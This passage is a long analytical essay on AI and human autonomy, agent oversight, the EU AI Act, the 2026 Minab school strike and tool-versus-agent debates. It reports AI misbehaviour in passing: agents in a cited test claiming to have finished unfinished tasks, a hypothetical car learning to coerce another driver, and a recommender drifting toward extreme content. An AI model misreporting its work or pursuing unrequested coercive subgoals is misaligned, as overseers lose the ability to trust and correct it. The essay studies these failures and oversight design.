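### The sailor who has forgotten the stars

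People can lose a skill without losing autonomy. Suppose Ana, a sailor, has forgotten how to find her position by the stars because she now has satellite navigation. She still reaches the ports she chooses, and more safely than before. If autonomy is an effective capacity to act on one's own values, Ana may have gained autonomy. Buijsman and colleagues accept arguments of this kind. They allow that a programmer who has become worse at writing code alone may have lost nothing that matters, provided she writes better code with AI than she used to without it.

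They also explain why the argument doesn't extend to every machine. Calculators have weakened people's mental arithmetic, but this is rarely a problem because calculators are very reliable and their serious failures are easy to spot. Serious failures in satellite navigation are also easy to spot. Ana would notice, for example, if it placed her boat on a mountain. AI systems are less reliable than calculators, and their mistakes are harder to see.

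To judge whether a system has gone wrong, a person needs some check that doesn't depend on it. The check can take much less skill than the system replaced. Ana has to recognise a headland and read a depth gauge, but she doesn't need a sextant. Shen and Tamkin think that people who supervise AI-written code can forget details of syntax, but must be able to read code, find errors and understand the underlying concepts. Their results are worrying because the AI group fell furthest behind in finding errors. In colonoscopy, the check takes nearly all the skill that the software replaced, because a doctor needs the same trained eye to notice an adenoma the software missed as to find one without it.

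Contesting a machine's output requires an understanding of the reasons for and against it, and someone who will listen. The doctor with the NarxCare warning has to know that medication for a sick dog is an innocent explanation. His training won't help him if he faces prosecution for acting on it. His patient can object without any medical skill, but she needs a doctor who still has enough to assess her objection.

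Whether people need to be able to manage without the machine depends on how likely it is to be unavailable, how bad that would be, and who could step in. Ana needs a backup in mid-ocean, but it could be a spare receiver or a crew member who can navigate by the stars. Most people can't set a broken bone, but this doesn't make them less autonomous as long as there are doctors. A society can therefore preserve a skill without everyone having it. But most of today's experts learned without AI, and if beginners stop acquiring the skill, nobody will replace those experts.

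The satellite navigation argument also applies only if the skill was just a means to something else. Ana may have gone to sea because she loved steering by the stars, and then she has lost something she valued for itself. More importantly, no device can make up for losing the ability to work out what one wants. Suppose Maya lets an agent settle her quarrels for so long that she can no longer tell when she owes somebody an apology. Even if the agent writes excellent letters, she can't judge whether she would want to send them.

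### Roles, warnings and practice

Buijsman and colleagues propose several ways to design decision support that protects skill. One is to give people and AI systems separate tasks, so that people aren't left correcting a machine's work. Attention drifts when errors are rare, and people who only make corrections get little practice. They cite a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening in which one radiologist and an AI system, instead of the usual two radiologists, read each image independently. If either suspected cancer, the patient went for further tests. This found more cancers with less work, and the radiologist kept reading every image unaided. The arrangement is promising, but the trial measured how well the screening worked, not whether radiologists kept their skills. Separating tasks also doesn't suit every job, since a programmer and a language model usually have to work on the same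 code.

Another proposal is to warn users when the system is likely to fail. Software could flag a case that looks very different from the system's training data, or note that some of a patient's painkillers came from a vet. Buijsman and colleagues prefer such warnings to current techniques for explaining AI outputs, which have done little to improve users' decisions in experiments. They acknowledge that evidence for the warnings is still lacking. Someone also has to anticipate each kind of failure. Users may assume all is well when no warning appears, so a doctor who sees no note about a vet might stop asking about pets.

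Where people and AI must share a task, Buijsman and colleagues suggest regular practice without the AI, as pilots practise flying by hand. They know of no trials of this either. In the Polish study, doctors still performed nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after the software arrived, so if their skill did decline, frequent unaided work was not enough to prevent it. Feedback might help. Zhou's clinic tracks each doctor's detection rate, which would at least reveal a decline, and has steps to improve low rates.

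The evidence on designs for learners is better. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers randomly steered some learners towards using an AI tool as a tutor instead of having it do the work. Later test scores rose in four. In the school mathematics trial, for example, pupils did better with a version of the tutor that withheld answers than with the standard version. In another of the six, written guidance made students paste in fewer questions but did not improve their exam results. *AI Cosmos* (2026) compared a tutoring system of that name with two other AI set-ups for learning to program. Students in all three groups attempted one problem with help only when needed, then solved another alone. Those who used the tutoring system improved the most, but each group had fewer than 20 people, and no group worked without AI.

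To protect people's values, Buijsman and colleagues recommend "positive friction", deliberate interruptions that prompt users to reflect on what they are doing. The closest test of this idea is *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), in which software randomly varied what trainee therapists did after each practice session. Trainees rated the exercise 1.29 points more useful on a seven-point scale when they received AI feedback and reflected on particular remarks than when they reflected on the whole session without feedback. Reflecting on particular remarks without feedback made no detectable difference to the ratings. Trainees rated only 91 of 171 sessions, and their ratings do not show whether they improved at therapy or would notice a change in their values.

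Buijsman and colleagues also want systems to adapt to each user's values, so that users don't drift towards the system's. This could protect people whose cultures the developers of today's models have largely ignored. But an assistant that adapts to its user can easily end up agreeing with her about everything. A hiring filter that adapted to a prejudiced manager would leave her values intact but treat applicants unfairly.

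## What human oversight of AI agents can achieve

A person who delegates to an AI agent becomes its supervisor and may not see its decisions until it has carried them out, whereas a doctor who uses detection software still makes every diagnosis herself. The engineer Thomas Sheridan, who studied remotely controlled undersea vehicles in the 1970s, divided the supervisor's job into five tasks: planning what the machine should do, teaching it the plan, monitoring it while it runs, intervening if something goes wrong, and learning from the result. Maya planned and taught in a few minutes before her leave, and she could learn from the log afterwards, but nobody was monitoring the agent or ready to intervene while it was apologising to Tom.

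Engineers classify human oversight by where the person stands relative to the system's loop of sensing and acting. With a human *in the loop*, the system can't act until someone approves. With a human *on the loop*, it acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it. A human *over the loop* sets the system's goals and limits before it starts and doesn't follow each action. Maya was over the loop, though the limits she set were vague. If the agent had shown her every reply before sending it, she would have been in the loop.

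### Why people are poor monitors

A person who has to approve every action may still control very little. Because of automation bias, people tend to accept a computer's wrong suggestions and overlook problems it hasn't flagged. In Yang's experiment, for example, some people approved a letter that only suspended an investment they still wanted to cancel. Explaining the computer's reasoning doesn't reliably help. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people rely more on AI recommendations without making the joint human-AI decisions more accurate. Another 2021 experiment reduced over-reliance by forcing people to think before accepting an answer, but participants found the system less convenient.

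Attention also declines over time. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony that designers automate a process because people are unreliable, then ask people to watch for its rare failures, which they do badly. She cited evidence that after about half an hour, even a motivated person can't keep paying attention to a display on which very little happens. Baum and colleagues add that anomalies come to look familiar. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat the number of AI agents that one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or error as an open question.

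People may also neglect chances to direct an AI system before fatigue sets in. In *Expecting Automation*, Stankowski (2026) observed 15 people setting corporate goals with an AI system. They expected it to do the whole job and neglected opportunities to direct it. Those who had structured reflection sessions with the system valued them, but when they used it informally, they soon tried to make it produce finished documents. This was a small design study, so it can't show how common the behaviour is.

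When oversight fails, a human operator who had little control over the automated system may take the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. After the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. Police said the driver had been streaming a television show, so she was partly at fault, but Uber had given her a job in which such lapses were likely.

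### A secretary that answers hundreds of messages a day

Baum and colleagues use the example of a research-group leader who has an agent handle her professional correspondence. The agent sorts messages, sends routine replies, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests, processing dozens of items an hour.

The agent would save her little time if she had to approve every reply. Suppose, using invented figures, that it handles 30 messages an hour for eight hours, or 240 a day. Without it, she would spend 45 seconds reading each message and deciding what to answer, and 15 seconds typing, which adds up to four hours a day. To check the agent's replies properly, she still has to read each message and decide on an answer, then spend perhaps ten seconds reading the agent's reply. This takes three hours and 40 minutes, so the agent saves her 20 minutes, minus the time she spends correcting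 it.

Suppose instead that she checks a random tenth of the messages, which takes 22 minutes. If the agent makes six mistakes a day, she will miss nine in ten of them on average, even if she recognises every mistake she sees. On slightly more than half of days, her sample will contain no mistakes. Over 20 working days, she would come across about 12 of the agent's 120 mistakes, which would still give her an idea of how often it goes wrong.

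Some faults are visible only across many messages. In another invented example, 20 students and 30 other people ask for meetings in one week, and the agent declines whenever the group leader is already busy. Students usually ask a day ahead, when 80% of her time is booked. The others ask weeks ahead, when only 20% is booked. The agent turns away 16 of the 20 students but only 6 of the 30 others. All 22 refusals are correct, but she would be appalled by the result. The agent has tracked her proximal reasons but missed a distal one, which is that she considers supervision one of her main duties.

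She could read all 22 refusals one by one without noticing the problem. A weekly summary would reveal it only if it compared students with everyone else, and by then the students would have lost a week of supervision. In a similar example from Baum and colleagues, the agent may have a good reason each time it forwards an unpublished manuscript to a colleague, but half a dozen such messages can spread confidential work much further than she would allow.

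### Setting the terms in advance

Baum and colleagues therefore want to add *anticipatory oversight*, which the principal exercises before the agent acts. She writes a *normative agenda* that explicitly states the conditions on which she delegates. It contains four kinds of content, shown here with invented examples for the group leader.

| Content | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and what comes first in a conflict | Keep correspondence moving, but put supervision before press enquiries |
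| Authorisation boundaries | Which actions, data and contacts the agent may use | Never send unpublished manuscripts outside the group |
| Considerations | What to weigh when the rules don't settle a case | Students depend on these meetings and rarely plan far ahead |
| Escalation triggers | When the agent must hand a decision back | Ask before refusing the same student twice in a month |

In 1954, Peter Drucker similarly advised managers to set goals and limits, leave subordinates to work, and assess the results. But a human secretary also learns a great deal that nobody writes down, and her employer can ask whether she understands why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that an AI agent lacks this professional background and that talking to it may not change how it behaves, so the principal has to state her reasons explicitly.

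This understates what language models learn from human writing. A good model could probably infer that a professor cares about her students, but noticing that a particular batch of messages puts those students at risk is harder. Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation in which language models handled ready-made ethical dilemmas well but struggled to pick out the morally relevant details in noisy contexts.

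Further facts can defeat the considerations in an agenda, so a list of fixed rules can't replace them. For example, the group leader may generally let the agent decline unsolicited press requests, but that permission lapses if the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator. The leader could not have listed every such exception in advance.

Escalation triggers require human approval only for selected cases. If a secretary agent's triggers sent its user ten messages a day, she could check them in about nine minutes. Choosing the triggers is difficult. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter controls for actions that nobody can undo, which seems sensible, but they count sending an external e-mail among them. Sending such e-mails is most of what a secretary agent does, so this rule alone would have her approving nearly everything again.

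Baum and colleagues divide the work into a repeating cycle of three phases. In the *specification* phase, the principal plans and teaches by writing the agenda. At *runtime*, the agent acts within that agenda. In the *inspection* phase, the principal compares what happened with what she wanted and revises the agenda. She may discover commitments she never wrote down, such as the priority of supervision, or choices that her reasons left open. Inspection may also give students a chance to object.

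For this to work, the software must preserve the reasons in the agenda, keep records that a person can understand and has time to read, and put revisions into effect quickly. The cycle also harms other people, because the students in the example lose a week before the group leader discovers her omission. Baum and colleagues suggest trying out an agenda in simulated runs first, which could catch some omissions, but would catch this one only if the simulated students also wrote at the last minute.

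### Whose reasons the agenda contains

The agenda also addresses Veluwenkamp's problem that reasons which apply to everyone can't show whose reasons a system is tracking. Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons in an agenda belong to the principal because of her roles. Everyone may have some reason to want students to do well, but the group leader has a particular duty to these students because she supervises them. Her roles also supply many of the agenda's defaults, such as her institution's rules on confidentiality.

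This identifies her reasons well enough for the purpose, though a strict consequentialist could say that the role only gives her a convenient share of a duty that everyone has. It also limits the theory to cases in which someone has a recognisable role. An agent can infer something about how Maya should treat Tom from her role as a project manager, but not whether she owes him an apology. Roles can also conflict, as when a student needs urgent help on the day a funder expects a report and the group leader has to decide which comes first.

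### Who answers when something goes wrong

Anticipatory oversight can fail in four ways. In a *specification failure*, the group leader forgets to mention supervision. In a *translation failure*, she mentions it, but the software turns it into something the agent can't use properly. In a *compliance failure*, the agent doesn't follow a usable instruction. In an *inspection failure*, nobody compares the results with the agenda. The group leader is responsible for a poor agenda or a skipped inspection, and the provider for faulty translation, agents that don't follow instructions, and unreadable records.

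These failures may be hard to tell apart in practice. If the agent neglects students after she has told it that supervision matters, the provider can say her instruction was vague, and she can say the agent ignored it. Records may not settle the dispute. In a 2026 test of working agents that Baum and colleagues cite, some agents reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. Baum and colleagues think current systems probably don't meet their requirements, and conclude that people should postpone high-risk uses of agents until agents meet them.

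Even a conscientious principal can't prevent every harm. Suppose the group leader writes a good agenda and inspects the results carefully, but a confidential draft still leaks through an exchange nobody could have foreseen. She is not to blame, so this looks like a responsibility gap. Baum and colleagues fill it with *strict moral answerability*, which one of them, Maximilian Kiener, had developed earlier. The collaborator whose draft leaked may demand an explanation from her, and she owes him one even though she did nothing wrong. The word "strict" comes from law, where some offences require neither intention nor negligence.

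The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people can answer only for harms they had an opportunity to avoid, and the group leader had no such opportunity when the draft leaked. Kiener replies that she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against leaks in general. She might now justify what she did, or admit a fault and show that it was excusable. She could also deny that the agent caused the leak, or argue that preventing it was not part of her role. If none of these applies, she can at least apologise. Blame becomes appropriate only if she can neither justify nor excuse her conduct.

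Kiener's reply works for leaks because any group leader knows they happen. But the collaborator may also want compensation, which an explanation doesn't provide. The group leader may also become a moral crumple zone, because she is much easier to find than the provider's engineers. Baum and colleagues deny that responsibility is a fixed quantity to be divided, so on their view a provider whose software was faulty would be fully answerable alongside her. This protects her only if someone can hold the provider to account.

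### Luck and the appearance of control

Suppose two group leaders write identical agendas, and only one receives the message that leads to a leak. It seems unfair to judge them differently. Baum and colleagues concede that their proposal changes where moral luck enters but doesn't remove it. Under the proposal, a principal is lucky if her agenda happens to cover the cases that arise. They argue that bad luck can't turn a reasonable omission into a fault, because answerability doesn't depend on fault. Still, only the unlucky leader will have to explain herself to an angry collaborator. That seems acceptable if all she owes is an explanation, but punishing her alone would be unjust.

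Agendas and inspection records could also create an illusion of control. An organisation could write an impressive agenda and regularly sign off inspections without changing what its agents do. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre". They say that their requirements can't prevent it but make it easier to recognise, provided someone is willing to look.

The group leader could test the agent directly by sending it last-minute requests from invented students, or by changing one line of the agenda to see whether its behaviour changes. This would test tracking itself, which paperwork can't show. But it would take time, and Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their cycle already demands more attention than a principal can give without support.

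### What people want to delegate and what they want to keep

Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each person judged nine of 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task). Travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health and emotional support had the lowest average, 1.51. Across all areas, people wanted to hand over the entire task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. People were divided over personal finance, with 17% choosing the entire task and 19% none.

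Communication had the highest share of people who wanted to hand everything over to AI, at 25%, even though scripted personal messages were among the cases that Claude users came to regret. But "communication" covers many tasks, and someone who wants AI to handle routine messages may still want to write her own apologies.

People wanted more automation when they trusted the AI agent, and somewhat less when they worried that it would make life less fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no detectable difference after the researchers adjusted for other factors. On average, people trusted an AI agent less than a human worker, and trusted a team of the two about as much as a human worker alone.

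Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted some automation how the AI should do the task. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66% asked for help or collaboration, 48% asked the AI to carry out the task, and 26% asked for both. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The researchers call the general preference "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and people keep control of important decisions.

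However, people explicitly reserved the right to review, approve or override the AI's actions in only 9% of the answers. The question didn't ask about approval, so people may have taken it for granted. The participants were also unusually familiar with AI, and they were judging imaginary agents. If few people think to require approval until something goes wrong, agents should prompt them to set limits at the start, perhaps by suggesting defaults that suit their roles.

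### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for unexpected behaviour, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The article specifically mentions automation bias and requires providers to help overseers remain aware of it. Awareness may not be enough, because warnings did little for people writing with the biased autocomplete program. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence.

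Article 14 does not apply yet. The EU postponed it through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex, such as employment and education, will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as lifts or toys, SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the date as 2 August 2028.

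Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight would help organisations comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, because an agent's unexpected behaviour may appear only across many actions. They leave open whether a deployment that fails their requirements would also break the law, since what Article 14 requires depends on a system's risks, autonomy and context. An ordinary secretary agent would probably not count as high-risk. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, although the most disputed recent test of human oversight is a military case.

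### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a US missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other reports give different figures. The US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System. This software combines information from satellites, drones and other sources and suggests ways to carry out strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven.

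The US military maintained that people stayed in charge. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, praised AI for helping commanders decide faster than the enemy could react. Briefly's *The Pentagon Is Using Palantir AI to Bomb Thousands of Targets* quotes a longer version of his statement, in which he also promised that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The press accounts of Minab don't contradict this, but they differ on how much the human decision mattered.

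Early reports blamed old data for the deadly strike on a school in Iran. The New York Times (2026) found that the school had been fenced off from a neighbouring military base between 2013 and 2016, and that a painted sports field and blue and pink walls had since been added. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that reviewers who had this outdated information and didn't compare new satellite images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt it.

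Later reports suggest that others had known of the problem. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites a CNN report in which three sources said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had flagged the changes in Minab in 2019, but the military's systems didn't share information and nobody saw the note.

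In September, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reported on an unreleased Pentagon review. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* traces the news of this review to Bloomberg. The review reportedly found that reliance on Palantir's system contributed to the strike, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Both headlines go further and blame the AI. Sources in an earlier Semafor report had blamed humans.

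The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. It remains unclear what part Maven played in selecting this building, how long the person who approved the strike spent on it, and whether anyone asked for a comparison of recent images. A thousand targets in a day is about 42 an hour, similar to the pace of the secretary agent. But many people were working at once, so that rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target.

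The Minab strike might have happened without AI. O'Connor recalls that the crew of a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, which investigators blamed on overwhelmed personnel. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, places Minab alongside mistaken US strikes in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that even if AI didn't create the faulty intelligence, it made it more dangerous by turning it into decisions faster, which left fewer opportunities to check it. Both arguments can be right, since a military that adopts fast software can also decide how much checking to require.

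If the person who approved the strike never saw the analyst's note, she had the authority to refuse but no reason to use it. Assuming that her commanders didn't want to bomb a school, the process failed to respond to the fact that mattered most to them. In that case, a human made the final decision but had very little control. If she saw a warning and ignored it, she had more control and more to answer for. Blame could also fall in the wrong place. People might blame an officer for a database that others failed to update, or blame the software instead of the officials who cut the staff responsible for protecting civilians.

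Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whether a human or a machine made the decision. He added that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features to prevent civilian harm. Such a feature could work like an escalation trigger, for example by blocking a strike until someone has looked at recent images. But if CNN's sources are right, the Pentagon's targeting platform already showed alerts about old intelligence, and officials went ahead without checking because it was quicker.

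## Whether humans should have priority over tools

Whoever approved the strike on Minab had formal authority over the software that helped to plan it. Most people who write about oversight assume that a human should have that authority, because humans have priority over their tools. But "priority" can mean several things. It can mean that an explanation of an action should begin with what a person wanted and treat the tool as the means. It can also mean that humans have greater moral standing, so their interests count for more, or that humans set the purposes and tools serve them. Finally, it can mean that humans should have final authority, so that a person's decision prevails when she and the tool disagree.

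One of these claims can be true when another is false. Suppose Ines, who is blind, tells her guide dog to cross the road, and the dog refuses because a car is coming. Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey in such cases. Ines set the purpose, since she chose where to go, and most people would say that her interests count for more than the dog's. But the dog's refusal explains why she is still on the kerb, and the dog made the final decision about crossing. Ines, however, chose to work with a dog that would sometimes disobey her, and she can go back to using a cane. Someone can therefore give up final authority over a single decision and keep it over the arrangement.

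### The tool view

Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, defends human priority in all four senses. She wants AI to remain "firmly under human control" as an advanced tool, while the people who use it act for their own purposes. In her view, an agent has forethought and intentions, and regulates and reflects on its own conduct, which current machines can't do.

Margaryan is answering the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who said on *The Daily Show* that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent", because it is the first technology that can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. The two mean different things by "agent". AI systems fit Harari's description, since they now carry out long tasks unaided and prove new mathematical results. Margaryan's definition also requires an agent to reflect on its conduct, and AI systems could do all this without such reflection. Harari also calls AI an agent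 to warn that it could take power away from people, which is a reason to keep it under control, as Margaryan wants.

Margaryan also rejects the popular idea that AI is a collaborator. She quotes critics who argue that "collaboration requires agents of similar status", meaning agents with comparable capacities for intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility. On this view, current AI systems lack these capacities, so people can't collaborate with them, and talk of collaboration wrongly puts persons and machines on the same level. Whether collaborators must be so alike is a question about joint action. But even if they must, the argument shows only that AI is not a partner. It doesn't show that AI is a tool, since some things, such as hurricanes, are neither.

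Her conclusion about control also needs separate support. Even if today's machines lack forethought and intentions, later ones might have both. If that lack were the only reason for keeping AI under human control, it would no longer apply once a machine could plan and reflect.

The philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas offer a version that is less exposed to this problem. According to Margaryan, they argue that developers should build AI systems as intelligent tools that help people flourish, and not as proxies for human agency. *Tool or Tyrant*, McCord's talk at an event the two philosophers organised, sets out the Aristotelian background. Aristotle distinguished goods people pursue for their own sake from goods that are useful for getting something else. The first kind includes activities in which people exercise their social, rational, creative and bodily abilities. No machine, however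 capable, can supply these activities, because they consist in people doing things themselves. A program that wrote to Maya's friends every week, for example, couldn't enjoy their company for her.

McCord, who chairs the Cosmos Institute, warns that many people who call technology a tool also assume that it is neutral and that only the user's choices matter. Aristotle thought a good life depends on tools, and dependence makes people vulnerable. Plato gave the example of writing, which lets people record what they know but weakens their memory. McCord adds the automatic toilet flusher, which removes "the tiniest act of virtue". He fears AI could lead to a soft despotism in which people passively consume what algorithms have taught them to want.

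Aristotle's description of slaves as living tools is a further reason for caution, because a person's moral standing doesn't depend on whether someone else has a use for her. The Aristotelian argument gives good reason to let human purposes guide technology, but classifying a future AI system as a tool doesn't settle whether it could have interests that count.

### A tool in one respect and an agent in another

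Prunkl suggests that tool and agent are different aspects of an AI system, not two kinds of system. In one of her examples, researchers altered Facebook feeds so that some users saw mostly negative posts from their friends and others saw mostly positive ones. The users' own posts then shifted in the same direction. The software was mainly a tool, because the researchers had decided in advance what to show people and used it to do so on a large scale.

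A hypothetical example shows the other aspect. Adam and Beatrix are in separate self-driving cars on a narrow lane, with Adam in front. Each car is designed to arrive quickly and safely, and each passenger can brake. Adam is nervous and brakes often, which delays Beatrix, but he doesn't dare to brake when her car is close behind. Her car might learn to follow him closely so that he doesn't brake. The car would then be coercing Adam, although neither Beatrix nor the programmers had asked for that.

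YouTube's recommendation software was both an agent and a tool. Its programmers wanted it to show relevant videos, but relevance is hard to measure, so they had it maximise the time people spent watching. The software learned that increasingly extreme and conspiratorial videos kept people on the site. Nobody had specified those videos, so the software behaved like an agent in finding them. But it was still the company's tool, because the company earned money from the extra viewing and tolerated the result.

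AI's roles as a tool and as an agent call for different remedies. If a company uses a system to manipulate people, regulators can restrict what it may use the system for. If a system finds harmful methods that nobody chose, engineers also have to test it and build in safeguards. Regulators might neglect testing and safeguards if they treat AI only as a tool, or fail to hold the company fully accountable if they treat it only as an agent.

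### Describing people and things in the same terms

The sociologist Bruno Latour found agency in much simpler objects. He helped develop actor-network theory, an approach to studying science and technology that explains events through networks of people and things. Under its principle of symmetry, researchers should describe humans and artefacts in the same terms when they explain an action, without assuming that the humans did the important part.

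One of Latour's best-known examples is a hotel key. A manager wants guests to leave their keys at the front desk, so he attaches a heavy weight to each key. In Latour's account, quoted in *The Concept of Activity in the Analysis of Hetereogenuous Networks* (Miettinen, 1997), most guests now hand in their keys, but they do it to get rid of an awkward object in their pockets, regardless of the manager's sign or their own politeness. The weight has transformed the manager's request, and an explanation that mentioned only what he wanted would leave out the weight's effect.

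Latour distinguishes intermediaries, which pass something on unchanged, from mediators, which transform what they pass on and change the parties they connect. An e-mail server that delivers Maya's words to Tom is close to an intermediary. Her agent is a mediator, because she asked for friendly relations and Tom received an apology and a meeting. It also changed their relationship, since Tom now believes she admitted a fault.

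The principle opposes what Latour calls the Prometheus myth, in which an all-powerful human imposes a form on shapeless matter. In his view, things also displace people's goals and help to redefine them, and engineers can delegate duties as well as physical work to things. A speed bump, for example, does part of a police officer's job. Latour therefore rejects human priority in explanation. He also denies that purposes come from humans alone, because a goal can change when people use a thing to pursue it. These views don't address whose interests count or who should decide, so they are consistent with the manager being able to take the weights off the keys.

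### What activity theorists reserve for humans

Activity theorists agree that tools shape action, but they attribute needs and purposes only to humans. Their approach goes back to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued in the 1920s that people usually respond to the world through tools and through signs such as language, which they get from their culture. He thought that each higher mental ability appears twice in a child's development, first between people and then within the child. For instance, a girl who counts aloud with her father later counts silently by herself. On this view, even a person's private thinking depends on cultural tools that other people made.

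Vygotsky's student A. N. Leontjev divided what people do into three levels. An activity has a motive and usually involves many people, an action has a conscious goal, and an operation is a routine way of carrying out an action. Miettinen wrote in 1997 that machines can easily take over operations, but that actions requiring concepts or imagination are much harder to delegate. AI agents can now perform some of these actions. Maya's agent did so when it set the goal of placating Tom and chose a meeting as the way to do it. The motive was still Maya's, because she is the one who has to work with him.

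Victor Kaptelinin and Bonnie Nardi turned this idea into a classification of agency, which Spinuzzi (2006) summarises in *Reading :: Acting with Technology*, a review of their book.

| | Produces effects | Carries out someone's intentions | Acts on its own needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural things | Yes | No | No |
| Artefacts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Domesticated animals | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Human beings | Yes | Yes | Yes |

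Animals qualify only partly in the last column because they act on biological needs but not cultural ones. With this classification, an activity theorist can accept that a speed bump acts and still deny that it acts in the same way as a police officer. The bump slows cars because traffic engineers wanted slower cars, and it has no stake in the result.

AI agents don't fit the table neatly. Beatrix's car has no needs, so it belongs with the artefacts. But nobody intended it to bully Adam, so the second column doesn't describe what it did. The classification should also cover systems that form their own goals while pursuing one that someone gave them. Such goals aren't needs, because the car loses nothing by arriving late, but they can conflict with what people want, as needs can.

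Miettinen, himself an activity theorist, has three objections to symmetry. First, it gives researchers no way to decide what to include. If every detail may matter and they have no theory for picking out the important ones in advance, a description of any large project could go on forever. Second, researchers who apply symmetry in practice end up following the most vocal people, such as managers and politicians, and say little about engineers, users or even the materials. Third, these researchers have no account of how people learn and plan, and the only human skill they examine closely is the political one of recruiting allies.

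His own case is a Finnish attempt to make ethanol from wood, which began after the oil crisis of 1973. A state laboratory, an alcohol producer and a pulp company worked together, using a fungus whose enzymes break wood down into sugars. After dozens of rounds of mutation, the fungus produced three times as much enzyme as natural strains. But the enzymes were hundreds of times weaker than those used on starch, and waste wood was hard to break down. The companies calculated in 1982 that a plant would lose money, oil prices began to fall the following year, and the funding for ethanol ended.

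The fungus and the wood clearly affected the outcome, as Latour would expect. But Miettinen points out that weak enzymes became an obstacle only because people wanted fuel that could compete with oil on price. The partners later found other uses for the enzymes, although the biology was the same. A symmetrical description can list everything that contributed to the result, but it can't explain why the result was a failure without referring to human purposes.

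The objection about learning and planning seems the strongest of the three. A researcher can deal with the first by asking a narrower question, and the second is a complaint about careless practice. A defender of Latour could even say that researchers who ignore the fungus aren't being symmetrical enough.

Spinuzzi counters that if human activity exists only because people, practices and artefacts change one another, Vygotsky's idea of mediation already seems to imply a kind of symmetry. Kaptelinin and Nardi anticipated this objection and answered it with their classification. Spinuzzi, who also considers himself an activity theorist, admired the answer but hadn't finished thinking it through. He also thought they judged actor-network theory by the goals of activity theory.

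The classification answers the charge, because two things can change each other without being alike, as a river and its banks do. Mediation therefore implies that people and tools influence each other, but not that both have purposes. In *Appropriating Theory*, Nardi similarly rejects the tendency to collapse the distinction between human and non-human, but values actor-network theory as a corrective to theories that understate the role of technology.

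Taylor and co-authors propose a middle position that grants humans "head status" and tools "complement status". Grammarians use the same terms. In "open the door", the verb is the head and determines what kind of phrase it is, while "the door" is the complement and supplies something the verb needs. On this reading, the proposal fits Maya's case well. There would have been no apology that week without the agent, but its work counted as handling Maya's correspondence only because of her purposes. The proposal is less helpful when purposes conflict. YouTube's software served the company's purposes and worked against those of many viewers, and granting humans head status doesn't settle which of these humans should have it.

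### Whether symmetry undermines human authority

The fact that people and artefacts both shape what happens doesn't make it arbitrary for people to always have the last word. Symmetry is a rule for describing how something came about, and it doesn't settle who ought to decide. The weight attached to a hotel key explains why guests hand the key in, but that is no reason to give the weight a role in running the hotel. A person could follow Latour in every description and still believe that humans should have the final say over every machine.

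A symmetrical description can even help people exercise their authority. An inquiry into Minab that considered only what the officers intended would miss the outdated label in the database and the note that didn't pass between the systems. Commanders who want to prevent another strike like it need to know about both.

Symmetry weakens the argument that humans deserve the last word because they alone bring actions about. Better arguments for human authority are that people have to live with the results, can answer to one another for them and, unlike the speed bump, have needs that can go unmet.

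The people who wrote with the biased autocomplete program had final authority over every sentence of their essays, but the software had helped form the opinions they were expressing. This is a reason to look more closely at what human authority amounts to in practice.

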